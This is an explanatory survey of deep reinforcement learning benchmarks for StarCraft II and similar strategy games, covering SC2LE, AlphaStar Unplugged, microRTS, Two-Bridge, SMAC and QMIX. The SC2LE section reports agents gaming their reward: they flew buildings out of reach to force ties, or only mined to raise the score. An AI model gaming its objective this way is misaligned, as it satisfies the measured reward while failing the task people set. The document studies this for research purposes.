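# Deep Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft II and Similar Real-Time Strategy Games: Benchmarks, Agents and Safe Play

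## What does a real-time strategy game ask of a learning agent?

StarCraft II is a military science-fiction computer game that Blizzard Entertainment released in 2010. It is a real-time strategy (RTS) game, in which players gather resources, build and fight at the same time, without turns. In August 2017, Blizzard and the AI company DeepMind published the StarCraft II Learning Environment (SC2LE), software that lets a program play the game. They intended it for research on deep reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a neural network improves by trial and error. In the accompanying paper, *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) presented the game as a harder class of problem than most earlier work had taken on.

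### One match

In a standard match, two players start at different places on a map, each with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather minerals and vespene gas, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, research into better technology, and an army, which the buildings produce. A player loses the match once all their buildings are destroyed. Matches last from a few minutes to an hour. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives about ten minutes as typical.

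Before the match, each player picks one of three races: the human Terrans, the technologically advanced Protoss or the swarming Zerg. Each race has its own units, buildings and mechanics, so a plan that works against one may fail against another. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. "Fog of war" hides the rest, so players have to scout by sending a unit to see what the opponent is preparing.

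Players distinguish micromanagement from macromanagement. Micromanagement means controlling individual units in a fight, for example pulling a damaged unit back before it dies. Macromanagement means running the economy, production and overall strategy. Players have to divide limited time and attention between the two, and strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. An exhibition match at the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition (2015), a yearly contest for programs that play the original StarCraft, shows how they interact. The Russian expert Djem5 met a program that had put its defensive towers at its second base. He ran his soldiers past the towers into the main base and killed the workers there, which crippled the program's economy and eventually won him the game. The organizers thought most of the competing programs would have stopped to attack the towers.

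Actions per minute (APM) measures how fast a human player acts. Vinyals and colleagues put most people between 30 and 300 APM, with professionals often spiking above 500. Matchmaking rating (MMR) measures how well someone plays. Like the Elo rating in chess, it rises with wins and falls with losses, and Blizzard's online service uses it to match players of similar strength. The resulting ranking, called the ladder, has seven leagues, from Bronze to Grandmaster. In the data that DeepMind used in 2019, an MMR of 3,500 was the cutoff for the top 22 percent of players.

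People can also play against the built-in AI, the scripted opponent that ships with the game. It has ten difficulty levels, and at the top three it cheats by getting extra resources or seeing through the fog of war. Its handwritten rules give it a narrow range of strategies, so it is easy to exploit once a player has found a weakness. A win against it is therefore weak evidence of general skill.

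### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning describes a match as a loop. At each step $t$ the agent receives an observation $s_t$, such as the visible map and its stock of minerals. It chooses an action $a_t$, and the game returns a reward $r_t$. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, written $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$: the probability of each action given the observation, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights of a neural network. The obvious reward in StarCraft is +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, with nothing before the end. (Designers who want to restrain an agent can add a separate number, a cost, that counts unwanted events.)

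Training aims to raise the return, the sum of all later rewards:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Alongside the policy, many agents learn a value function $v(s)$, which estimates the expected return from a given situation.

Actor-critic methods use both a policy, called the actor, and a value function, called the critic. Suppose the critic values the agent's position at 0.2, and the agent attacks and wins, for a return of 1. The return is 0.8 higher than the estimate, so training makes that attack more likely in similar positions. If the agent had lost, for a return of −1, the difference would have been −1.2 and training would have made the attack less likely. This difference, $G_t - v(s_t)$, estimates what researchers call the advantage of the action. Subtracting the critic's estimate helps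 separate the quality of a move from the quality of the position, so a win from a position already valued near 1 changes the policy very little.

A large update can still ruin a policy, since the games used to compute it were played with the old policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2017, addresses this with a method called clipping. It divides the new probability of an action by the old one and stops rewarding the change once the ratio leaves a narrow range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. If the agent used to attack in some position 10 percent of the time and attacking turned out well, the update gains nothing from raising that above 12 percent. To gain from a further increase, the agent has to play more games with the new policy. Clipping removes the incentive for large changes but doesn't prevent them, and it lets training reuse each batch of games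 several times. OpenAI used a scaled-up version of PPO to train OpenAI Five, the agents that beat a professional team at the battle game Dota 2.

None of this is specific to StarCraft. The trouble starts when the method meets the game.

### Hidden information

Unlike a chess board, the current view in StarCraft may leave out information that decides the game, such as an army the opponent has built out of sight. A policy that reacts only to the current view cannot use what a scout saw two minutes ago, so strong agents have some form of memory and base each choice on the whole history of observations and actions.

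Players also have to use actions to look around, because the screen shows only one part of the map in detail and they must move the camera to see another. Camera moves were the most common action in the human games that Vinyals and colleagues collected in 2017, making up 43 percent of all actions.

The same team trained networks on 800,000 human games to predict the winner from one player's view at a single moment. The predictions were no better than chance for the first two minutes and were right 65 percent of the time at fifteen minutes. The fog of war explains only part of this, since the networks had no memory and professional commentators, who see both sides, often pick the wrong winner too. Still, the results suggest that a critic's estimates can be rough for most of a match.

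### A hundred million actions

SC2LE has approximately $10^8$ possible actions, depending on the game's resolution, according to Vinyals and colleagues. *DeepMind and Blizzard open StarCraft II as an AI research environment* (Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds, 2017) gives this figure for a small screen of 84 by 84 points and compares it with about ten actions in an Atari game.

Nearly all of that number comes from one command. To select a group of units, a player draws a rectangle around them with the mouse. SC2LE records the rectangle as two corners, plus a yes-or-no choice about whether to keep the units already selected. Each corner can fall on any of 84 × 84 = 7,056 points, which gives

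$$2 \times 7{,}056 \times 7{,}056 = 99{,}574{,}272$$

versions of the command. Lim (2017), in *pysc2 RLagents*, went through the interface function by function and reached a total of 101,938,719. Every attack order, building placement, special ability and camera movement together supplies the remaining 2.4 million.

The famous figure therefore depends less on the game than it seems to. It grows with the fourth power of the screen's width, so at 64 by 64 points the rectangle command would have about 34 million versions. It also includes many duplicates, since a player can start the same rectangle from any of its four corners. For AlphaStar, DeepMind's later agent, Vinyals and colleagues counted about $10^{26}$ choices per step in the same game. AlphaStar's interface let it address any subset of its units and decide when to act next, which multiplies the combinations.

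No network can try a hundred million options one by one, but each option has parts. An agent can first choose the function (say, "select rectangle") and then fill in its arguments. If it picks each coordinate separately, the arguments of the rectangle command need 2 + 4 × 84 = 338 outputs in place of almost 100 million. The price is that independent choices ignore one another, although the right place to click depends on what the click is for. The remedy is to choose the parts in order, each in light of the ones before:

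$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \prod_{l=0}^{L} \pi_\theta(a^l \mid a^{<l}, s)$$

Here $a^0$ is the function and $a^1$ to $a^L$ are its arguments. When Vinyals and colleagues trained networks to imitate human players, this change raised the share of exactly predicted screen positions from 9.5 to 10.5 percent.

The set of available actions also changes during play. A player cannot order a move with nothing selected, so SC2LE supplies a list of legal functions at every step, and agents set the probability of all others to zero. The number of units changes too. Weights & Biases' *Gym RTS*, a guide to cheaper RTS research, notes that standard PPO generally assumes a fixed number of outputs, and handles this by splitting a player's action into separate actions for each unit.

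### Thousands of decisions, one result

StarCraft II updates 22.4 times a second at the faster of its two standard speeds. The first SC2LE agents acted on every eighth update, which their designers equate to about 180 actions per minute. A ten-minute match then has about 13,400 updates and 1,700 decisions. The agent receives one number at the end for the result of the whole match, even though it may have lost because of a building it put up in the third minute.

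Discounting makes this worse. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, a common setting, a win 1,700 decisions away is worth about 0.00000004 at the start of the match, too little to provide a useful signal. With 0.999, it is worth about 0.18. AlphaStar therefore used no discount on the match result, so a late win counted as much as an early one.

Vinyals and colleagues tested a standard actor-critic method under these conditions. Their agents played against the easiest built-in AI, and games were declared a tie after 30 minutes. When the reward depended only on the result, no agent learned to win a single game. The most successful agent learned to lift its Terran buildings off and fly them out of reach, which made it hard for the opponent to win within the time limit. A tie gave a reward of 0, compared with −1 for a loss.

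To reward the agents more often, the team also tried Blizzard's running score, which adds up a player's resources, research, units and buildings. Mining raises the score, losses lower it, and training a soldier leaves it unchanged because the soldier's value replaces the minerals spent on it. Most agents ended up keeping their first workers mining and building nothing more. In both experiments, the agents did fairly well on the reward they were given but played StarCraft very badly.

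Exploration is hard for the same reason. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. Aircraft might work better, but the agent's first attempts with them will lose games, so training pushes it back to ground units. Random variation is very unlikely to produce the long, exact sequence of orders needed to build an air force and use it well. DeepMind therefore started AlphaStar's training from recorded human games.

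### Strategies that go in circles

A learning agent needs opponents near its own level. In self-play, the agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so the opposition improves as the agent does. DeepMind's chess and Go programs learned this way. The method can fail when strategy A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. An agent can then keep cycling through the three strategies, beating its latest version each time but returning to the strategy it started with.

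Churchill, in *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)*, reports such a circle among the top three programs of a 2011 StarCraft tournament. Skynet, which took first place, beat UAlbertaBot in 26 of 30 games, UAlbertaBot beat Aiur in 29 of 30, and Aiur, which took third, beat Skynet in 19 of 30. No single ranking of the three, including one by MMR, can show that the third-place program beat the first-place one.

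One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the agent trains against an even mixture of all its past versions. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture approaches a Nash equilibrium, a blend of strategies that no opponent can exploit. Vinyals and colleagues compared this method with plain self-play in a reduced setting with one map and one race. They measured forgetting by an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. Plain self-play scored 46 percent and fictitious self-play 69 percent. But the plain self-play agent was far stronger against a separate set of test opponents, with an Elo rating of 1,519 against 1,143. In fictitious self-play, the agent spends much of its training on old opponents that it already beats almost every time. AlphaStar's league, a population of current and past agents that train against one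 another, was an attempt to combine the speed of plain self-play with fictitious self-play's resistance to forgetting.

### The scripted bots

The programs in Churchill's tournament belonged to an older line of work. In 2009 programmers released BWAPI, an interface to StarCraft: Brood War, the 1998 expansion of the original game. Yearly competitions between programs, or bots, began in 2010. The first had 26 entrants and separate events for small battles and the full game. From 2011 the organizers held only the full-game event and required entrants to publish their source code so that newcomers could build on earlier bots.

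Programmers wrote most of the bots' strategy by hand. Some bots added a simulator to predict the outcome of a fight, and some recorded between rounds which of their scripts worked against which opponents. This kind of learning only chose among existing scripts, but it helped Aiur raise its win rate from 63 to 73 percent during the 2015 event. A bot with a single narrow plan could also do well. ZZZKBot, which skipped economic development and attacked at once in every game, finished second of 22 with an 88 percent win rate.

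The same plan failed against Djem5, a strong human player, who scouted ZZZKBot's base with a worker, saw the attack coming and easily stopped it twice. He won all seven of his games against three of the top four bots that year. As late as 2019, according to Vinyals and colleagues, no StarCraft bot had beaten a professional or even a high-level casual player, although the best bots could do things no human can, such as see the whole map at once or take tens of thousands of actions per minute.

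## Which environments offer the full game or a reduced one?

SC2LE made the full game of StarCraft II available to learning agents in 2017, but the standard methods of that year could not win it. AlphaStar Unplugged keeps the full game but makes the problem smaller by having agents learn from recordings of human matches instead of by playing. MicroRTS is a much simpler strategy game that runs on one ordinary machine. Two-Bridge uses StarCraft II but reduces it to moving and fighting on a single map.

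### The StarCraft II Learning Environment

SC2LE consists of a Linux version of the game that runs without a display, Blizzard's programming interface, and the Python library PySC2, which connects this interface to a learning agent. The game waits at each step for the agent to choose an action, so a large network can run without a time limit.

An agent receives "feature layers" instead of the picture on a human player's monitor. Each layer is a grid of numbers that shows one property, such as unit type, health, owner, or whether fog covers the area. The screen layers show the part of the map under the camera in detail, and the minimap layers show the whole map coarsely. The agent also gets some plain numbers, including its stock of minerals and gas. Vinyals and colleagues played the game through these layers and found that a 64 by 64 grid was fine enough for a person to select and control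 small units.

Each action in SC2LE consists of a function and its arguments. There are about 300 functions and 13 types of argument. To move a selected unit, a human player presses M, holds Shift if the order should wait for earlier ones to finish, and clicks on a destination. SC2LE combines these steps into one action, `move_screen(queued, screen)`. The first argument sets whether the order waits, and the second is a point on the screen. The agent must first select the unit with a separate action.

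The designers copied the human interface because it makes human recordings easier to learn from and keeps agents from steering every unit separately at a speed no person could match. It also makes the problem harder. According to *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018), agents have to work out where the units are from image-like layers, and splitting play into single mouse clicks makes learning much harder. SC2LE also includes a raw interface, which lists every visible unit with its exact position and accepts orders for any unit without selecting it first. Vinyals and colleagues considered this cheating in a comparison with humans and did not train on it. AlphaStar Unplugged and Two-Bridge use versions of it.

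Developers can choose between two rewards, the match result and Blizzard's running score. The running score measures each player's performance separately, so both can score highly in the same match, and a high score does not guarantee a win.

The release also included seven mini-games, short scenarios on small maps that each test part of the game. In MoveToBeacon, a single marine (the basic Terran soldier) earns a point each time it reaches a marker. In CollectMineralShards, two marines pick up scattered minerals. Three mini-games involve combat. FindAndDefeatZerglings requires exploration, while DefeatRoaches and DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings pit the marines against enemies that call for different tactics. The last two test the economy. CollectMineralsAndGas rewards the agent for gathering resources, and BuildMarines rewards it for building marines.

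Vinyals and colleagues trained three network designs on each mini-game with A3C, an actor-critic method that runs many copies of the game in parallel. They ran each design 100 times with randomly chosen settings. The table shows the highest average score from any of these runs, next to the average scores of a DeepMind game tester, whom the team rated as a novice, and a Grandmaster player.

| Mini-game | Random actions | Best agent (2017) | Novice | Grandmaster |
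|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToBeacon | 1 | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| CollectMineralShards | 17 | 104 | 133 | 177 |
| FindAndDefeatZerglings | 4 | 49 | 46 | 61 |
| DefeatRoaches | 1 | 101 | 41 | 215 |
| DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings | 23 | 96 | 729 | 727 |
| CollectMineralsAndGas | 12 | 3,978 | 6,880 | 7,566 |
| BuildMarines | below 1 | 6 | 138 | 133 |

The team described the agents' level as comparable to a novice's. That is true on MoveToBeacon, FindAndDefeatZerglings and DefeatRoaches, but on BuildMarines the novice scored 23 times as much as the best agent. The best of many untrained networks scored 8 on that mini-game, higher than any of the training runs. The table shows the best of 100 attempts, so a typical run did worse.

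A network trained to imitate recorded human games built more units than any of these agents did on BuildMarines, even though it played the full game with every action available. Vinyals and colleagues concluded that imitation was a promising way to start training, and AlphaStar later started this way and reached Grandmaster level.

Each training run in these experiments also required 4.8 billion game updates (600 million decisions at eight updates each). One copy of the game ran at 200 to 700 updates per second on a full-size map, and at that speed a single run would have taken 79 to 278 days. The team split the work across 64 parallel threads.

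### Learning from recordings: AlphaStar Unplugged

Training on recordings avoids most of that simulation. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) created a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded games. They argued that learning by trial and error is unsuitable and unsafe for many real-world uses, and that earlier offline benchmarks were too simple to show whether offline learning works.

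Blizzard has published about 20 million StarCraft II games from its ladder. Mathieu and colleagues kept only games from a narrow range of software versions and players with an MMR above 3,500. This left about 1.4 million games, or more than 30 years of play. Each game provides two episodes, one from each player's side. An average game has about 15,000 updates, but the dataset includes only the moments when the player acted and the delay until the next action, which makes the episodes 12 times shorter.

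Agents must play all three races on ten maps. Developers may run an agent in the game to measure its strength but may not train on those games. During training, the network also receives the matchmaking rating (MMR) of the player it is imitating. At test time, the developers set this rating to its highest value so that the agent plays like the best players in the data.

All six of the benchmark's reference agents build on behavior cloning, which trains a network to predict a human player's next action. The fine-tuned version is then trained further on games won by players with an MMR above 6,200.

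Offline actor-critic uses the match results to improve on the cloned policy. Normally, the critic keeps changing along with the policy. When Mathieu and colleagues tried this offline, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from what the human players had done. They avoided this by training the critic on the human games and then freezing it. A variant, emphatic offline actor-critic, also changes how much weight each update gets.

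MuZero Supervised learns to imitate human players and also learns a model that predicts how the game will continue. The agent uses this model in a tree search to compare about 20 possible actions before choosing one. Search helped during play but not during training, where the policy quickly collapsed to a few actions whose value the agent overestimated.

The benchmark tests each agent against seven opponents: the six reference agents and the "very hard" built-in AI, the strongest that does not cheat.

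| Agent | Lowest win rate against any of the seven | Elo rating | Win rate against the very hard AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero Supervised with tree search | 50% | 1,578 | 95% |
| Emphatic offline actor-critic | 43% | 1,563 | 97% |
| Offline actor-critic | 43% | 1,548 | 98% |
| Fine-tuned behavior cloning | 36% | 1,485 | 95% |
| MuZero Supervised | 30% | 1,425 | 92% |
| Behavior cloning | 25% | 1,380 | 88% |
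| Very hard built-in AI | 3% | 1,000 | 50% |
| Final AlphaStar (2019) | 100% | 2,968 | 100% |

Mathieu and colleagues call the first measure robustness and define it as one minus the lowest win rate. But their published numbers make sense only as the lowest win rate itself, since otherwise the final AlphaStar would score 0 percent. The top agent's 50 percent may be its result against itself, because it is one of the seven opponents.

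Win rates against the built-in AI barely separate the six agents, and the agent with the highest rate ranks only third by Elo. The original AlphaStar network from before it learned by playing, in a version trained on all three races, is a more informative opponent. The top three agents won 90 to 93 percent of their games against it. None of them comes close to the final AlphaStar. The Elo gap implies that the best offline agent would beat it in about one game in 3,000. Learning by playing rather than from recordings may not explain the whole gap, since the final AlphaStar also had a separate network for each race and used several orders of magnitude more computing power.

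Training only on players above 6,000 MMR lowered the win rate against the very hard AI from 84 to 65 percent, because it left only about 65,000 of the 2.8 million episodes. Memory helped less than one might expect in a game with fog of war. Networks with an LSTM, a common type of memory, won 70 percent of games, compared with 84 percent for networks without memory. A transformer, a newer design that can look back over earlier observations, reached 89 percent, but only with twice as much training. The team had the resources for only one training run per setting, so small differences may be due to chance.

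Many other established methods brought no real improvement over behavior cloning. Four of them won about 83 to 84 percent of their games against the very hard AI. Deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of every action and works well on Atari games, won none. Each step allows some $10^{26}$ actions, and the recordings leave out nearly all of them, so an agent has to guess what the missing ones are worth. The match result is also a poor guide to how well someone played, since the winner of a game between two weak players would lose to the loser of a professional match.

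### A smaller game: microRTS

MicroRTS (µRTS) is a strategy game that Santiago Ontañón built for research. Two players compete on a small grid with one resource, two kinds of building and four kinds of mobile unit. According to *Comparing Observation and Action Representations for Deep Reinforcement Learning in μRTS* (2019), the game keeps the features that make larger strategy games hard for AI. Players act at the same time and under time pressure, their actions take time to complete, and there are many possible combinations.

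In 2021, Shengyi Huang, Ontañón and two colleagues presented Gym-µRTS, a Python interface that connects µRTS to standard reinforcement learning software. Their experiments used a 16-by-16 map without fog of war or randomness. The agent sees the whole map as 27 layers of ones and zeros. Its network either chooses an order for one unit at a time until every unit has one, or produces orders for every square at once, in which case the game ignores the squares where the player has no units.

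Gym-µRTS is harder than StarCraft II in one respect, because the agent must repeatedly tell each worker to move one square north, harvest from the next square and bring the load back. An SC2LE agent can select some workers and click on a mineral field. The game then finds the path, and the workers keep collecting until they receive another order.

The rules of Gym-µRTS are simple enough that it can list every illegal order, including those with illegal arguments. SC2LE lists only which functions are legal, so an agent can still choose a legal function with a useless target. When the Gym-µRTS team ruled out only illegal types of action, performance hardly changed. Ruling out illegal arguments as well improved it considerably, and the team expects SC2LE agents would benefit from the same change.

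Gym-µRTS also rewards agents throughout the game. A win earns 10 points, each combat unit produced earns 4, and each new worker, harvested resource or valid attack earns 1. Producing three combat units therefore earns more than winning. Training runs that differed only in their random seed usually earned similar rewards, but their win rates could be very different.

The best agent trained for 63 hours on one machine with a single GPU, three virtual processor cores and 16 GB of memory. It won 91 percent of its games against 13 older bots, four of which it had trained against. It always started from the same corner of the same map. Training took 300 million steps, or about 1,300 per second. Three copies of StarCraft II running at 2017 speeds would produce roughly 75 to 260 decisions per second, not counting time spent on learning. Training games were also short, with a limit of 2,000 updates.

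### Between the mini-games and the full game: Two-Bridge

*Two-Bridge* (Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) argues that StarCraft II still lacks an environment between the full game, which requires more computing than most groups can afford, and the mini-games, where simple agents already reach top scores. The paper identifies the same problem in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a popular set of small battles. In these smaller tests, units start close to their goal, so an agent has little need to find a route or decide what to do first.

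Two-Bridge is a map divided by a cliff, with two bridges as the only way across. The agent controls five marines and wins by bringing one to a beacon or killing all the enemy marines. Either one ends the episode, so the agent has to choose between them. It loses if all its marines die or five minutes of game time run out. There is no economy or fog of war. The built-in AI controls the enemies, which stand still until provoked.

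The units and the beacon start in randomly chosen regions, so an agent cannot memorize a single route. The suite has nine variants, which combine three, five or eight enemies with one of three layouts: both goals are about equally far away, the enemies are closer, or the beacon is closer.

The agent sees a coarse minimap, 32 by 32 points, of the terrain and both sides' units, and a list of every unit's health. The list leaves out exact positions because they would make searching unnecessary. Each marine can wait, move in one of eight directions or attack an enemy within range.

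Agents earn points for approaching the beacon or the enemies and for damaging or killing enemies, and lose points when their own marines take damage. At the end, reaching the beacon adds 25 points, killing all the enemies adds 10, losing every marine subtracts 10, and running out of time subtracts 15. The beacon is worth more at the end because agents earn more points from combat along the way.

Panda and colleagues tested three established methods. MaskPPO is a version of PPO that rules out illegal actions, and here it uses one network to control all five marines. MAPPO, also based on PPO, treats each marine as a separate agent but trains them with a shared critic. QMIX also treats the marines as separate agents. It estimates the value of each marine's actions and combines the estimates into a value for the team. Panda and colleagues trained each method three times on every variant, for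 10 million steps each time, and tested it on 32 episodes after every 50,000 steps.

When both goals were equally far away, no method improved steadily, and win rates generally stayed below 60 percent. Placing the enemies closer did not help. The agents made clear progress only when the beacon was closer, with MAPPO improving the most. QMIX did worse than the other two in these layouts, and all three still had unstable results.

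Panda and colleagues also examined how the final agents won and lost over 96 episodes per method and variant. Most failures were timeouts. Combat wins were rare even with five marines against three, an advantage the team had expected to make fighting easier. They suggest that the agents fail to commit to either goal.

The low scores on Two-Bridge may also be due to short training. The SC2LE baselines trained for 60 times as many steps on each mini-game, so the scores do not show that the methods tested on Two-Bridge cannot solve it. The scores are also not exactly comparable between methods, because only MaskPPO lost an extra point for each of its marines that died.

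Earlier trials had a different problem. The list of available attacks revealed whether and where enemies were present, so agents could find them without searching. Agents often won by combat in the easiest variants of one such trial, but the team later judged these results unreliable.

All the experiments ran on one workstation with a single GPU, but they were slow. In the earlier trials, a run of 5 million steps took five to six days. Two-Bridge works reliably on Windows and macOS but is less stable on Linux, the usual system on large computing clusters.

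### How the environments compare

None of these papers defines a safety cost separate from the reward, though some rewards include a penalty for losses. DefeatRoaches, for example, gives 10 points for each enemy killed and subtracts 1 for each marine lost, so an agent that sacrifices nine marines to kill one roach still gains a point. With a penalty like this, enough kills can make up for any number of losses. A designer who wants to limit losses regardless of what the agent gains would have to add a separate cost.

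| Environment | Scope | Opponent | Length of episode | Hardware | Separate safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC2LE, full game | Economy, building and combat, with fog of war | Built-in AI | Up to 30 minutes in the baselines | 64 parallel threads in the baselines | None |
| SC2LE, mini-games | One part of the game each | Enemy units in three, none in four | Fixed time limit | 64 parallel threads in the baselines | None; DefeatRoaches deducts points for dead marines |
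| AlphaStar Unplugged | Full game, learned from recordings | Built-in AI and six reference agents | About 11 minutes on average | Not stated | None |
| Gym-µRTS | Simplified full game, without fog in the experiments | Scripted and search-based bots | Up to 2,000 updates in training and 4,000 in tests | One GPU, three virtual processor cores, 16 GB of memory | None |
| Two-Bridge | Movement and combat, without fog | Built-in AI that waits until provoked | Up to 5 minutes | One workstation with a 20 GB GPU | None; the reward deducts points for damage to the agent's marines |

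## What does the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge measure?

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of small battles in which each allied unit is a separate agent, with no economy and nothing to build. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues released it in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) as a common test for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn to pursue one goal as a team. Most papers in that field had used their own small problems, which made progress hard to measure.

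In SMAC, each unit chooses its own actions from what it can see around it, and the units have no channel for sending messages. In SC2LE, by contrast, a single agent commands the whole army. Samvelyan and colleagues had applications such as self-driving cars and drones in mind, and did not intend SMAC as training for the full game.

### The battles

A map's name usually lists its units. In 8m, eight marines fight eight marines. In 3s5z_vs_3s6z, three stalkers (Protoss units that shoot) and five zealots (Protoss units that fight at close range) face three stalkers and six zealots. D4MARL's *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC)* lists 23 maps. Samvelyan and colleagues tested 14 of them, not including 3m or 8m.

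Each agent sees the units within a radius of 9 and receives their distance, relative position, health, shield and type. A teammate outside that circle looks the same as a dead one. An agent can attack only within a radius of 6, so it has to approach an enemy before shooting. It can stop, move in one of four directions or attack a particular enemy, and a dead agent's only action is to do nothing. An agent that faces $N$ enemies therefore has $N + 6$ actions, which is 9 in 3m and 70 on the map with 64 enemies. StarCraft units normally fire back when attacked, but SMAC switches this off for the allied side, so the agents have to learn to fire back.

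To win, the agents need the micromanagement techniques of human players. One is focus fire, in which several units attack the same target. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-Based Scripts* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a marine 45 hit points and 6 points of damage per shot, so killing one takes eight shots. If three marines each shoot at a different enemy marine, all three enemies keep firing until the eighth volley. If they all shoot at the same one, it dies in the third volley and the enemy loses a third of its firepower. One of the nine shots is wasted, which players call overkill. On other maps, the agents have to retreat while shooting ("kiting") or block a narrow passage.

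A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat. The time limit is 60 steps on the 3m map and 400 on the longest maps. The main score is the win rate in test battles, which Samvelyan and colleagues measured by pausing training every 10,000 steps and playing 32 battles without random exploration.

The difficulty setting appears to have no effect on how the enemy fights. Samvelyan and colleagues set the built-in AI to "very difficult", level 7 of 10. *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lighter version of the environment, reports a test on three maps with the same random seed and allied agents that acted at random. Changing the difficulty left the rewards identical to at least ten decimal places. After a further test without any AI player, the SMAClite team concluded that the built-in AI never gives the enemy units an order. The units follow one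 command in the map file, which sends them towards a point, usually where the allied units start, and has them attack whatever they meet. Samvelyan and colleagues' 2019 paper states that the difficulty level does affect how the enemy fights, but the wording suggests that a "not" is missing.

### One team, many partial views

Samvelyan and colleagues model each battle as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP:

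$$G = \langle S, U, P, r, Z, O, n, \gamma \rangle$$

There are $n$ agents. $S$ is the set of true states, and each true state $s$ includes the position and health of every unit on the map. At each step, every agent $a$ chooses an action $u^a$ from the set $U$, and these choices form the joint action $\mathbf{u}$. The function $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{u})$ gives the probability of each next state, and $r(s, \mathbf{u})$ is a single reward for the whole team. Agent $a$ sees only an observation $z^a$ from the set $Z$, given by the function $O(s, a)$, rather than $s$ itself. Its policy $\pi^a(u^a \mid \tau^a)$ depends only on its own history $\tau^a$ of observations and actions. As before, $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

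The agents share one goal, but each sees only part of the environment, and the outcome depends on what all of them do at once. This makes learning harder in two ways. The team reward doesn't show how much each agent's action contributed. And because an agent's teammates are also learning, an action that worked earlier in training may fail later.

A single controller for the whole team would avoid both problems but have too many joint actions to choose from. In 8m, each marine has 14 actions, so the team has $14^8$, or about 1.5 billion, combinations. Eight separate agents need only 8 × 14 = 112 outputs in total.

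Most SMAC methods use a compromise called centralised training with decentralised execution. During training in a simulator, the algorithm may use the true state and every agent's observations, but in the test each agent must act on its own history alone.

### What the reward counts

By default, agents receive a "shaped" reward throughout the battle. At each step, Samvelyan and colleagues add up the damage to enemy units, 10 points for each kill and 200 points for winning. They then scale the result so that the most a team can earn in a battle is about 20:

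$$r_t = \frac{20}{R_{\max}} \left( \text{damage}_t + 10 \cdot \text{kills}_t + 200 \cdot \text{win}_t \right)$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible total before scaling. In 3m, the three enemy marines have 3 × 45 = 135 hit points. Adding 30 points for the kills and 200 for the win gives an $R_{\max}$ of 365, so each raw point becomes about 0.055 after scaling.

| Result in 3m | Raw points | Scaled reward |
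|---|---|---|
| Win, all three allied marines survive | 135 + 30 + 200 = 365 | 20.0 |
| Win, one allied marine survives | 135 + 30 + 200 = 365 | 20.0 |
| Defeat, two enemies dead and the third down to 15 hit points | 120 + 20 = 140 | 7.7 |
| Defeat without hitting anything | 0 | 0 |

The default reward has no penalty for allied losses. Losing a marine matters only indirectly, because it can no longer deal damage and the team is less likely to win. Once the win is safe, keeping the marine alive adds nothing to the team's reward. Sacrificing it can even increase the team's discounted reward if that ends the battle sooner, because with the discount factor of 0.99 that Samvelyan and colleagues used, a reward that comes one step earlier is worth about 1 percent more. The alternative "sparse" reward, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, doesn't penalize casualties either.

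Some researchers change these values. The SMAC interface in DI-engine, a reinforcement learning library, subtracts the health that the agents lose. Bai and colleagues deduct one point for each percent of health their side loses and five for each of its units that dies. Such rewards give agents a reason to protect their own side that standard SMAC agents lack. But damage and losses still count toward the same total, so enough damage to the enemy can outweigh the losses, as in DefeatRoaches.

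### QMIX

QMIX, which Rashid and others first published in 2018, became the standard method for SMAC. It is a form of Q-learning, so each agent takes the action with the highest estimated value. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) places QMIX between two simpler approaches. At one extreme, independent Q-learning (IQL) trains each agent alone and treats its teammates as part of the environment. At the other, a fully central method would estimate a value for each joint action, and 8m has 1.5 billion of them.

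First, each agent's network combines its latest observation with a memory of earlier ones to estimate a value $Q_a(\tau^a, u^a)$ for each action. In the SMAC experiments, all agents shared one network, which also took each agent's identifying number as an input. Each agent then picks its highest-valued action, except for occasional random choices during training.

Next, a mixing network combines the values of the chosen actions into one value for the team, $Q_{tot}$. During training, a second set of networks computes the mixing network's weights from the true state, so the same marine can count for more in one situation than in another.

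Training compares $Q_{tot}$ with a target that includes the reward the team just received:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{u}'} Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}', \mathbf{u}', s')$$

It then adjusts all the networks to reduce the squared difference $(y - Q_{tot})^2$. The correction passes through the mixing network to the individual agents, so the team's reward shapes each agent's values without anyone having to specify each agent's contribution.

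The target requires the best joint action, which would again mean searching 1.5 billion options. QMIX avoids this with a condition on the mixing network:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_a} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } a$$

Under this condition, called monotonicity, the team's value cannot fall when one agent's value rises. QMIX ensures this by making all the mixing weights zero or positive.

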